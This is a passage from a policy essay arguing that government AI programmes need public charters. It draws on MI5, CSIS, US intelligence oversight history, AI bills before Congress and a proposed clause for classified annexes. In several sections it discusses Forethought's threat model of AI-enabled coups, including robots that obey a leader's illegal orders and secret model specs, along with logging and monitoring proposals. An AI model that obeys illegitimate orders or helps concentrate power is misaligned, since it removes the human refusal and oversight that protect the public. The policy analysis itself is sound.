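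| Notice | Who must see instructions that stay unpublished | The US Case-Zablocki Act, as amended in 2022 |
| Review | Who checks the body's work from outside | Canada's review agency |
| Expiry | When the mandate lapses unless someone renews it | The US Federal Advisory Committee Act |

Mission statements and company usage policies resemble charters but lack their force. A mission statement describes what an organization hopes to achieve, and departing from it breaks no law. A usage policy binds customers by contract, but the company can change the policy or bargain it away, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions on the Pentagon. The policy also covers only that company's product, so an agency that dislikes the terms can buy a different model.

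A published directive is closer to a charter, since officials have to obey it, but the official who issued it can usually withdraw it without anyone else's approval. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. The Super Intelligence Force has a document called a "charter", but it is apparently unpublished, and the president could replace it whenever he liked.

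### A closed list of functions

Britain's Security Service, MI5, worked without a statute for its first 80 years. From 1952 its main instructions were a six-paragraph directive from the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, to its director general. He told MI5 to defend the realm against espionage, sabotage, and people whose actions "may be judged to be subversive of the State", without saying who would make that judgment. The public first read the directive in 1963, when the judge Lord Denning printed it in his report on the Profumo scandal.

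Maxwell Fyfe did tell the director general to do only what the task required and to keep the service free of political bias, but no court could enforce these instructions. In 1985 a former MI5 officer, Cathy Massiter, disclosed that the service had treated Patricia Hewitt and Harriet Harman, who had worked for a civil liberties group, as subversives. Hewitt and Harman took their case to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time screened complaints for the European Court. In 1989 the Commission found that the directive did not count as law, because nobody could enforce it and it did not define MI5's discretion clearly enough.

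Parliament had passed the Security Service Act a few weeks earlier. The act made MI5 responsible for protecting national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, foreign agents, and attempts to undermine parliamentary democracy "by political, industrial or violent means". It also gave MI5 the job of protecting Britain's economic well-being against threats from abroad. The director general must ensure that MI5 does nothing to further the interests of any political party.

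The list leaves some room for interpretation, because Parliament did not define "national security" and named particular threats only as examples. The words "political" and "industrial" could cover much lawful campaigning. But when ministers wanted MI5 to help the police fight serious crime after the Cold War, they had to ask Parliament for the new function. Parliament added it in the Security Service Act 1996 after a public debate. The CIA, by contrast, had acquired covert action through a Top Secret annex.

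Canada's list was narrower. In 1975 the cabinet secretly directed the security branch of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to monitor and investigate certain threats, and also to deter, prevent and counter them. The last three verbs could cover dirty tricks as easily as surveillance. Earlier in the decade, officers had burned down a barn to stop a meeting and copied the membership list of the Parti Québécois, a legal separatist party. The McDonald Commission, which investigated the branch, recommended in 1981 that a civilian agency take over the work under a public statute.

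The resulting act of 1984 created the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The act defined four kinds of threat and excluded lawful advocacy, protest and dissent unless people combined them with one of the four. CSIS could collect information about these threats where "strictly necessary", analyze and keep it, and advise the government, but the act contained no provision for countering them.

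In 2015 Parliament gave CSIS the power to disrupt threats. The bill was one of the most heavily criticized of its time, and in 2019 a new government amended the law to list the intrusive measures that a judge could approve. A public list therefore makes the government request each new function where opponents can hear, and lets a later parliament limit the powers an earlier one granted, but it does not keep an agency small.

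### Rules that people can know

People can learn from a list of functions what a body is for, but not what it may do to them. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 states, including Britain, has interpreted this to mean that the law must be accessible, so that people can find it, and foreseeable, so that they can tell roughly how it will apply to them, with a lawyer's help if necessary.

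The requirement that law be foreseeable is hard to apply to secret surveillance, because a suspect who could foresee a wiretap would stop using the phone. In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a man whose phone the police had tapped had no right to know when officials might be listening. But it held that the law must tell the public the circumstances and conditions in which officials can listen, and that English law was too obscure to do so. In *Weber and Saravia v. Germany* (2006), the court listed what a surveillance law must cover: the offenses that can justify interception, the categories of people affected, a time limit, how the material is handled, precautions for sharing it, and rules for deleting it.

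British governments argued that publishing much more would help criminals and spies. In *Liberty v. United Kingdom* (2008), the court examined a statute that required ministers to make "arrangements", which were kept secret, for choosing which intercepted messages officials could read. By then Britain had published a code of practice on similar matters under a newer law, and the judges took this as a sign that the government could have published more about the old system without endangering national security.

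If an agency used an AI model to read citizens' posts, the rule would require a published law specifying what kinds of people the model may profile, on what grounds and for how long, and who sees the results. The agency could still keep secret whom it was profiling. The rule is a limited model for a charter, though, because it does not bind the United States and it protects individuals whose rights the state interferes with. A secret directive about which company supplies the navy's AI would probably never come before the court.

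### Telling Congress about what stays secret

Even a well-drafted charter leaves room for unpublished instructions, so someone outside the executive has to know that they exist. Congress has solved a similar problem with international agreements. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, passed after a Senate inquiry uncovered secret military commitments to several governments, required the State Department to send Congress every agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its taking effect. Secret agreements went to the two foreign affairs committees.

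Presidents could avoid the act by calling a deal non-binding, and agencies often reported agreements late. Congress rewrote the law in December 2022. The secretary of state must now send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees a monthly list of new agreements, with their texts and a detailed description of the legal authority for each. The law also covers non-binding instruments that could significantly affect US foreign policy. The State Department must publish most of these texts on its website within about four months. Classified texts are exempt, but Congress still receives them.

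The same system would suit presidential directives. Each month the White House would send Congress a list of every directive and annex, with the text and legal authority for each. In 1991 the executive branch would not give congressional auditors even the titles. With a monthly schedule, Congress would receive the directives without having to know enough to ask for them. Having to cite the legal authority may also help a government lawyer notice that a phrase like "other functions related to intelligence" is a weak basis for a new program.

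One exception in the 2022 law should not be copied. Congress left out non-binding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities, and the same exception here would exempt much of what a government does with AI. Presidents would object more strongly to having to report directives than agreements, because a directive is an order to their own staff. That is a fair argument for protecting drafts and advice from disclosure, but a weaker one for protecting an order that agencies are already carrying out.

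Canada has a more limited version of the rule. A minister can give CSIS, the country's intelligence service, written directions without publishing them, but under the 1984 CSIS Act an outside review committee must promptly get a copy of each one.

### Review and expiry

That committee's successor, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, examines national security work across the Canadian government. It can see almost anything except cabinet confidences, which are records of ministers' own discussions. This leaves a gap if a cabinet decides on a new function, though the agency should still receive the direction issued to carry out the decision.

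An American charter would have to specify who can dismiss its reviewers. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had examined the telephone records program, and left it with too few members to act. The Government Accountability Office, formerly the General Accounting Office, is better protected because it works for Congress and the president cannot remove its head. Forethought proposes giving it more capacity to audit AI in national security. The office would also need a clear right to see classified directives, which its auditors lacked in 1991.

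The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 offers a model for expiry and already uses the word "charter". Under the Act, a committee that advises the government cannot meet until someone files a charter that states the committee's objectives and duties and names the official it reports to. If the committee does more than advise, the charter must also give the legal authority for that work. Most committees end after two years unless the government renews them.

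The act exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials. Two members of the Super Intelligence Force, Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, reportedly take part from outside government, so the act might apply if they have a vote and are not officials in some other capacity. Courts have read the exemption broadly, and the White House could probably restructure the force to qualify for it.

An expiry date does little if the person it restrains can extend it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Section 215, the telephone records law, lapsed in 2020 because its renewal needed a vote that Congress never completed. A good expiry clause therefore requires a vote for renewal or, at the least, a new public document with new reasons.

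### The charter Congress did not pass

The Church Committee wanted clauses like these for the whole US intelligence community. It wrote that the executive should no longer define the intelligence director's responsibilities alone, as it had since 1947 through orders and council directives. A Senate subcommittee was drafting an "overall charter" in February 1977 that might be ready by late spring, according to the CIA's *Admiral Turner's Question re the Chapter of the Church Committee's Report* (1977).

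In February 1978 Senator Walter Huddleston introduced a 263-page bill with separate charters for the CIA, the NSA and the FBI's intelligence work. The bill listed the agencies' functions, restricted spying on Americans, and banned assassination and several other covert actions, such as causing floods or epidemics.

The bill was so detailed that almost everyone found something in it to oppose. Intelligence officials thought the bans and approval procedures would make them slow and timid. Civil liberties groups complained that writing the agencies' powers into law would authorize some surveillance of Americans not suspected of any crime. Legislation also looked less urgent because President Carter had signed his own public order on intelligence two weeks before Huddleston introduced the bill.

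Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in November 1979, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan the next month. In January 1980 Carter asked Congress to remove unwarranted restraints on intelligence gathering. Huddleston tried again with a shorter bill, but the Senate kept only a few pages about reporting to Congress, which became the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980. The act required the agencies to keep two committees informed.

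Executive orders supplied the rest. President Ford had issued the first in 1976, Carter replaced it in 1978, and Reagan replaced Carter's in December 1981 with Executive Order 12333. Reagan published the order, which is still in force in amended form. It sets out each agency's functions, bans assassination, and requires the attorney general to approve the procedures for collecting information about Americans. On paper it contains much of what Huddleston wanted.

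Three presidents wrote three versions of the executive order in under six years, and none needed a vote. The Justice Department has also taken the view that a president can depart from an executive order without announcing it. The order, like the published part of NSPM-11, is a public description of a mandate that the executive still controls. The failure of 1980 suggests that a charter bill should be short and that its supporters have limited time after a scandal.

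### What people have proposed for AI

An AI charter would need a clause that older charters did not, covering the document that describes how a model should behave, often called a *model spec*. When a secret function depends on people, officials have to tell those people about it, and some may refuse or talk. Forethought gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. A model can carry out a function without any such people, because its developers can train the function into it. The model spec is then part of the agency's mandate, and a charter that ignored it could leave the most important instructions secret.

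Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes that for high-stakes uses such as military work, the full spec should be shared with several outside bodies and a redacted version published. Independent auditors would have enough access to check that the redactions were justified. Legislators from all the major parties would still see the details that are too dangerous to publish.

The same paper sketches rules for legitimate use, under which government AI should follow the law and not serve partisan interests. No one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and the military should develop its systems with AI from several independent projects, so that one developer's hidden instructions could not spread through all of them. The ban on partisan use closely resembles the one in MI5's statute. But Forethought would confine government AI to "legitimate state functions", and a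 president could argue that almost anything is one. A charter would need to list those functions, or the phrase would work much like the open-ended clause of 1947.

To enforce such rules, Forethought's policy paper proposes that agencies log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which they would have to preserve. Software would flag suspicious behavior to an oversight body, perhaps a court like the surveillance court or a committee of Congress. AI suppliers often cannot do this monitoring because government contracts may forbid them to keep any data. Logs would make AI easier to audit than human officials, who rarely write down every step. But most logs of classified work would stay classified, so they would help reviewers more than the public. Forethought also admits that some rules would slow the adoption of AI, and prefers those that add protection with few drawbacks.

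*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) deals mainly with lines of authority. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), though she doesn't argue that it should. She defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would be binding. The board would decide whether the project could train a model at a new scale or use one internally for research, and technical staff would first have to present evidence that the step was safe. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority.

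Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee nuclear weapons plants, as a precedent for her board's membership. The statute requires its five members to be experts confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three can belong to one party. The safety board can only make recommendations, but she wants hers to be able to stop the work. She also suggests a special inspector general. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and within 60 days the public gets a version that leaves out material that would threaten national security.

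The public would then know who can halt the project, but not what the project is for. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps the board out of strategic decisions about using AI to avoid giving it too much power, and leaves the risk of concentrated power for separate study. A president could therefore comply with every safety requirement while giving the finished model a secret political or military purpose. The board's statute would also need a clause setting out the functions of the project itself.

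The fullest draft is the plain-English treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for an organization that does not exist. The treaty is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites. It states the project's aims, defines its main terms, and names the founding countries. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, including what values to train into the models, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The arrangement is explicitly interim, and governments would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

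The paper describes itself as a work in progress and says many details are surely wrong. It is still useful as a piece of drafting because it puts the purpose and the voting rules in the same public document. However, its aims include preventing "destructive or destabilising applications", and countries would disagree about whether a particular military use fits that description.

### The bills in Congress

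Lawmakers have focused on private developers. By early December 2026 they had three main proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the proposals will be hard to pass because Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary.

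Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23. It would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to hire outside auditors. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write the detailed rules through the ordinary public procedure for regulations. The bill publicly sets its threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary could raise it but would have to explain the decision on a public website. Trump's June order, by contrast, left the threshold for covered models to a classified process.

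The bill also handles emergency powers much as a charter should. The secretary of commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, but officials could still do so on other grounds, such as export control, which is how the government took Anthropic's models offline in June.

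The new office's functions would be public, but the bill does little to establish the office itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary in a single line of its definitions. The secretary of commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote, unlike every other under secretary in the department. An earlier draft gave the work to CAISI, the government's existing testing center, with its own founding section and $100 million a year. The July bill mentions neither the center nor a budget. A regulator that depends this heavily on one cabinet secretary could take informal orders, as the testing center apparently has.

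The bill's most important words for government use of AI are those that exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exception is partly reasonable, because a company should not have to treat every lawful military operation as a disaster to prevent. But it leaves the government's own mandate unchanged, and government lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful, possibly in secret.

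*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been reworking the bill and that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the end of November. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news outlet Transformer, compares it with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from a bipartisan group in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

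Any of the three would publish a mandate for directing developers, a considerable improvement on a framework that companies could read but not photograph. None is written to publish a mandate for the government's own use of AI. Schiff's separate Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, introduced in June, comes closer. It would set limits and oversight for the Pentagon's AI weapons and surveillance systems, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*.

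| Proposal | What it would make public | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Who can approve or halt an AGI project | The project's purpose |
| Forethought's rules for use | Limits on government AI; redacted model specs | An exact list of functions |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Aims, voting rules and duration | Which military uses the aims allow |
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator's powers over developers | The government's own use |
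| MONITOR Act | A power to approve releases | The government's own use |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluators' access to companies; powers to slow development | The government's own use |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Limits on the Pentagon's AI weapons and surveillance | Other agencies' use |

### Rewriting the annex clause

Much of this gap results from section 3(d) of NSPM-11, in which Trump put no limit on what the classified annex could contain. A replacement could read as follows.

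1. The President may issue a classified annex to this memorandum. The annex may direct how an agency carries out a function listed in the public Schedule. It may not add a function, widen one, or waive a limit in the public text. An instruction that does so has no effect.
2. At least 15 days before the annex takes effect, the National Security Advisor shall send the full text to the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress. The annex has no effect until they receive it.
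3. On the day the annex takes effect, the Advisor shall publish a summary in the *Federal Register*. The summary shall name each agency that the annex instructs, the listed function involved, the legal authority, and the expiry date.
4. The annex expires after two years. The President may replace it only by following paragraphs 1 to 3 again.
5. The same rules apply to any amendment, and to any legal interpretation of the annex or Schedule that agencies must follow. In an emergency an amendment may take effect at once, if the Advisor sends it to the committees within 48 hours.

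Paragraph 1 depends on the Schedule, and Trump's memorandum has no equivalent. He told agencies to find missions where AI could help, which is an open-ended instruction. The charter's drafters would have to list functions such as translating and sorting lawfully collected foreign intelligence, defending government networks, testing commercial models for security risks, and planning military operations under a human commander. An entry such as "supporting national security" would be too broad to exclude anything.

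Suppose the annex specifies which model the NSA should use on intercepted Russian messages and how to hide that choice from Russia. The instruction falls under the first function on the list, so it can stay secret. The public summary would give only the NSA's name, the function, the statute and a date. An instruction to profile domestic political groups would have no effect, because no listed function would cover it. An order to study commercial models for use in cyberattacks would not fall under the function of testing models for security risks, so the president would have to add an offensive function to the public Schedule, without naming any target or technique.

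The 15-day period is practical because Trump gave officials 90 days to write the annex, so it cannot have been an emergency measure. The 48-hour exception is based on the rule on findings for covert action. Two years is the length of a Congress and the usual life of an advisory committee. An annex issued on September 3, 2026, would lapse in September 2028, before the next president took office.

Paragraph 5 responds to the telephone records program, in which the government enlarged its power by reinterpreting one word. A new reading of "testing" or "foreign intelligence" would have to go to the committees, and the public would learn that the new reading existed. The clause makes no exception for a program like the atomic bomb, which would be revealed by publishing its function. Congress could add an exception by letting the leaders of both parties in each house agree to delay publication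 of a new function for a year at a time, but any such exception would tempt officials to use it for more ordinary programs.

In a presidential memorandum, this clause would not bind the president who signed it or his successors, since any of them could delete it. To make it part of a charter, Congress would have to enact it, along with the Schedule. Forethought notes that the annual defense and intelligence bills are a realistic way to do this, since Congress has to pass them. Congress could back the clause with a sanction by adding that no agency may spend money on an instruction that fails these conditions. A president who claims that Congress cannot tell him how to command troops would have a much weaker claim to money that Congress has refused.

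## The argument for public charters and the objections to it

The case for giving government AI bodies public charters rests on one moral claim and four practical ones.

1. A government may exercise power over people only under rules they can know about.
2. It can publish a body's functions and limits without exposing its operations.
3. Committees, courts and inspectors that work in secret cannot take the place of publication.
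4. AI makes secret mandates more dangerous, because fewer people need to know of an order and fewer could refuse it.
5. Public charters restrain officials in practice.

The claim about AI makes the argument for public charters more urgent, but the argument could succeed without it. The argument does require that charters affect what officials do, and the evidence on that point is more mixed than on any other.

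### Publication as a condition of law

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that a government undermines law itself when it keeps its rules secret from the people they govern. He was replying to H. L. A. Hart, who held that a thoroughly evil rule can still be valid law. Their dispute concerned Germans who had used Nazi laws against their enemies. In one case, in 1944, a woman who wanted to get rid of her husband, a soldier, reported him for criticizing Hitler at home. A military tribunal sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. At her trial after the war, she argued that his remarks had been a crime under Nazi law.

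Fuller answered that much of what the Nazis called law lacked features that any legal system needs, whatever its aims. There were rumors of secret statutes, including one that legalized the killings in concentration camps. He asked whether anyone would want postwar courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws before deciding what rights citizens had. In *The Morality of Law* (1964) he listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law, including keeping the rules secret from those who must follow them.

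This argument is strongest for rules that the public has to obey, since nobody can have a duty to follow a rule that the government hides from them. But most directives on government AI apply to officials rather than the public. A defender of secrecy can therefore accept everything Fuller wrote about citizens' duties and still think that rules for officials need not be public.

Fuller anticipated this reply, noting that officials often sincerely regard unpublished instructions as matters of internal organization, although an agency's internal procedures can seriously affect citizens' rights and interests. An order to profile political donors with an AI model, for example, would bind only the agency's staff but would affect the donors. He also saw that unpublished instructions can give a published law an "outrageous interpretation", so that nobody outside the government knows what it means.

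Unpublished rules can confuse officials too. The *Harvard Law Review* article *Government in Ignorance of the Law*, published shortly before Congress created the *Federal Register*, argued that citizens and their lawyers needed full and prompt information about what the executive was ordering. Around that time, federal lawyers discovered that they had spent about a year enforcing oil production quotas under a provision that an executive order had accidentally deleted.

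Not everyone agrees that secrecy makes a rule invalid. On Hart's view, a rule is law if it passes the tests that officials accept for recognizing law, and a secret directive could pass them. Nelson argues in his thesis that a legal theory's features make it more or less likely to allow for secret laws. Fuller himself conceded that probably every modern state has had trouble with unpublished directions. He thought only a total failure to publish would prevent a legal system from existing, so by his standard a few secret directives do not make the United States lawless.

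But hiding a legally valid directive can still be wrong, so the moral claim does not depend on who was right about validity. The claim should be narrowed to say that people should be able to know about a government power when its use could seriously affect them. That covers an AI system that screens travelers but not an order about who maintains the navy's software.

### What adversaries could learn

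Officials often object that adversaries can read charters too. If the public learns that an agency may use AI to search financial records, money launderers learn it as well and can switch to cash.

In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that the government should withhold details of AI model testing that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He argues that the point of testing is to create trust, and that a hidden process invites suspicion that companies passed because of their political connections.

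A British case gives some evidence of why officials hide programs. MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications, secretly held "bulk personal datasets" of passport, travel, financial and other records, mostly about people of no interest to them. The government admitted that the datasets existed in March 2015. *Privacy International and Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2016), a ruling by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, quotes an MI5 policy from 2010. The policy called MI5's bulk financial data a high "corporate risk" because the public did not expect the service to have it, and predicted unfavorable press coverage. That passage is about embarrassment, though MI5 may well have had operational worries too.

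The agencies also kept finding the data useful after the public knew about it. In August 2016, David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported a proven operational case for these bulk powers in work against threats ranging from terrorism to child sexual abuse. His finding does not show how many targets changed their habits after the disclosure, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that such powers work only if nobody knows they exist.

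Adversaries can probably exploit published limits more easily than published functions. If a charter protects journalists from AI surveillance, for example, a spy may pose as a journalist. But the government can publish the protection and keep secret how it detects impostors. Officials can publish most functions and limits at fairly low risk, though some military limits and programs like the wartime atomic bomb are exceptions.

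### Whether closed oversight is enough

Several bodies already oversee the US government's secret activities. Congressional committees receive briefings, the surveillance court approves some programs, and inspectors general investigate agencies from the inside. If these overseers reliably stopped abuses, the public would have less need to read the rules.

Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) gives three reasons to doubt that a court or expert panel could settle disputes between the president and Congress over secret information. The members of such a body would have to judge whether a president was concealing wrongdoing or only keeping a delicate negotiation from an indiscreet member of Congress, which requires political knowledge that outsiders lack. They would also have to weigh harms and benefits that nobody can measure objectively. Finally, politicians would try to control the body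 because its decisions mattered, and citizens could not tell whether they had succeeded, since it would meet in secret. Sagar thought the criticism of the surveillance court after Snowden's leaks confirmed this last point.

Committees can know about a program but be unable to do much about it. A few members of Congress knew about torture and the NSA's surveillance under Bush. In *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, a review of Sagar's book, Posner explains that they could object to the executive, but it could ignore them. They could not tell the public without breaking the law, except perhaps in a speech on the floor of Congress, and the executive might have stopped briefing them if they had spoken out. The Claremont Review of Books quotes Sagar's conclusion that the executive has a "stranglehold" on national security information. Sagar also expects the public to grow suspicious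 of the overseers, whose conduct it cannot see.

Closed oversight has a better record than this suggests. Aftergood (2014) points to an executive-branch panel that hears classification appeals. From 1996 to 2012, it overturned agencies' decisions completely in 27 percent of its cases and partly in another 41 percent. A law Congress passed in 1992 opened millions of pages on President Kennedy's assassination, often over the agencies' objections. Posner describes inspectors general as "quite independent". According to Manosevitz's review for the CIA's journal, Sagar himself thinks Congress investigates well once a leak has alerted it.

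These successes mostly involved shallow secrets, meaning ones that outsiders already knew to ask about. Everyone knew, for example, that Kennedy had been shot. But nobody can appeal the classification of a document they have never heard of. The record is encouraging for shallow secrets, but it offers little evidence about a directive whose existence nobody suspects.

Good closed oversight was not enough by itself to make the British datasets lawful. From December 2010 a commissioner, Sir Mark Waller, inspected them twice a year. He asked for a list of every dataset, reviewed the reasons for keeping each one, and checked how the agencies prevented misuse. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found this oversight adequate but still ruled that the datasets had breached the right to private life until March 2015, because the public could not have foreseen them. The judges treated oversight and publicity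 as separate requirements.

Sagar relies on leaks, which he calls "bitter medicine", and does not conclude that governments should publish charters. In his view, an official may leak classified information if it reveals an abuse of public authority, the evidence is clear and convincing, and the threat to public safety is not disproportionate. The official should also disclose as little as possible and do so openly, though anonymous leaks are justified when they expose gross wrongdoing.

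A charter would make these conditions easier to apply. Manosevitz reports that Sagar sees a serious problem in leakers who act on their own sense of right and wrong without regard to the law. An official who could show that an order exceeded a published limit would have a standard that the public shared. Overseers could also tell the public which clause an agency had broken without describing the operation. A government would still need people with clearance to examine what the public can't see, but a charter would help them do that work better.

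### Fewer people to refuse

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers to carry out their orders, and fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could end this dependence if a government replaced them with systems that obeyed one person. A leader planning to seize power would then have fewer people to persuade, and fewer who might warn the public.

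In one of the paper's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a standoff with a rival country. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots therefore obey some illegal orders. This would be dangerous even if only part of the army were automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units could not intervene.

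Much of this depends on future automation. The April 2025 paper assumes AI far beyond what existed then, able to surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning. The robot scenario also assumes that armed forces deploy such systems widely. AI has advanced very quickly since, but armies still consist mostly of people. Forethought's later policy paper cites reports that US forces used Claude in their raid on Venezuela and to help with targeting in Iran. Those reports show that frontier models have been used in military operations, but not that the people involved could no longer refuse.

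A less dramatic version of the argument requires much less automation. A secret program to watch political groups once required many analysts and clerks, any of whom might object. A model could now do most of the reading, and only a few engineers and supervisors would have to know its purpose. Insiders such as Christopher Pyle in the US Army and Cathy Massiter at MI5 exposed such surveillance. Sagar's preferred safeguard depends on people like them, so an agency that automates their jobs weakens that safeguard.

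But human refusal was never very reliable. Thousands of people worked in the CIA's covert operations without revealing their mandate, and Stellar Wind ran for four years before the press exposed the wiretapping. AI systems might also refuse orders. Forethought describes a proposal for "law-following AI", in which developers would train government systems to obey the law and not just their instructions. Its supporters still have to decide which laws a model should follow and how it should handle doubtful cases. If officials trained the model on a secret legal opinion, it could carry out that opinion more faithfully than any human employee.

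The premise is already true for surveillance and analysis, where models can replace people who might have objected or leaked. For coups, it is a reason to prepare early, and Forethought thinks safeguards must be in place before AI can meaningfully help with one. Forethought also expects most takeovers to need secrecy, because too many people would resist if they knew in advance. A charter would give the remaining staff, and perhaps the models, a public standard for identifying illegitimate orders, though it would not stop a determined leader.

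### Section 94: a secret power alongside public statutes

Britain is the hardest test of whether charters work. MI5 had a public statute from 1989 and GCHQ from 1994, yet both later collected communications records in bulk under secret instructions from ministers.

The instructions relied on section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984, which let a minister give telephone companies any directions that seemed "requisite or expedient" for national security or foreign relations. In 2003, Parliament changed this wording to "necessary" and required directions to be proportionate. The minister had to show Parliament each direction unless he thought disclosure would harm national security, foreign relations or someone's commercial interests. He could also forbid the company to reveal it. When Parliament passed the act, Britain had only landlines, and the companies' records contained only subscriber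 details and call lists for billing. The first commercial mobile call came in January 1985, and dial-up internet access in 1992.

GCHQ obtained its first direction for bulk data in 1998, and MI5 began using such directions in 2005. Companies sent the agencies regular feeds showing who had contacted whom, when, where and how. The feeds sometimes included a phone's location, but not what people said or wrote. GCHQ drew on them for about 5 percent of its original intelligence reports.

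Ministers did not have to give either agency a new function, because both were already responsible for protecting national security. Parliament had also passed public rules on obtaining communications data. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a designated official had to judge each demand necessary and proportionate, and a notice to a company lapsed after a month unless renewed. But the act also preserved powers in other laws, including section 94, though a reader would naturally have taken the public rules to be the whole system. Lawyers for Privacy International, the campaign group that brought the case, called such provisions "trapdoors". In October 2016 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that argument and held that the bulk collection was lawful under domestic law.

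Privacy International won its claim under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges found that the public could not have foreseen the collection, because ministers had never explained it to Parliament, even while members were debating the 2000 act. They also found that nobody had supervised it adequately. Parliament's intelligence committee had learned of the directions before the public did, but the tribunal said the committee's secondary role could not replace proper oversight. The National Law Review notes that the breaches lasted up to 17 years.

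| | Before the government admitted the practice | After November 4, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | None on bulk collection from companies | Rules on acquiring, using, sharing and deleting the data, with some details still secret |
| Oversight | Two commissioners with fragmented responsibilities | A commissioner with more staff, whose inspectors could sample requests in MI5's system |
| Right to private life | Breached | Respected, though the tribunal postponed its decisions on proportionality and on sharing data with other bodies |
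| The collection itself | Regular feeds | Regular feeds |

Admitting the practice therefore changed the rules and the supervision but did not stop the collection. The tribunal still allowed the agencies to keep detailed procedures "below the waterline", as long as the published rules gave people enough of an idea of what officials could do. The new oversight soon had some effect. MI5 agreed to a new procedure after the commissioner criticized it for letting officials who were not independent enough approve access to the data.

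The government had also published a draft bill, which, according to the UK Government's *ECHR Memo*, accepted most of the recommendations in Anderson's earlier report on investigatory powers. Under the resulting Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judge must approve a minister's warrant for bulk communications data. Ministers can still send companies general national security notices, but not mainly to do something that requires a warrant. That restriction addresses the problem Privacy International's lawyers had called a trapdoor.

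Even so, the new act did not guarantee compliance. In 2019 the public learned that MI5 had failed to protect and delete some of the data it had collected under warrants. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held some of that data unlawfully for years.

One clear, published limit did hold throughout. Parliament had made it a crime to intercept the contents of communications without lawful authority, and both sides accepted that the agencies had never used section 94 to do so. But for other data the agencies did use section 94, an older, vaguer power that let them avoid the newer rules. A charter should therefore state that officials may not use another statute to get around it.

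Clear wording is not always enough to restrain officials. Congress had made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act the "exclusive means" for wiretapping, but a government lawyer set it aside for Stellar Wind in an opinion that almost nobody was allowed to read. A British tribunal could hear campaigners' case on agreed or assumed facts, without making them prove that an agency had examined their own data. American courts usually require more evidence that plaintiffs were personally harmed, so an American charter would need to say who can enforce it. Charters restrain officials only under these conditions, and a list of functions alone would probably restrain them much less.

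### Lists that go out of date

AI changes so quickly that a list of functions written this year could be obsolete by the next. An agency might have to respond to a kind of attack nobody had imagined, and lawmakers could take months to authorize the response.

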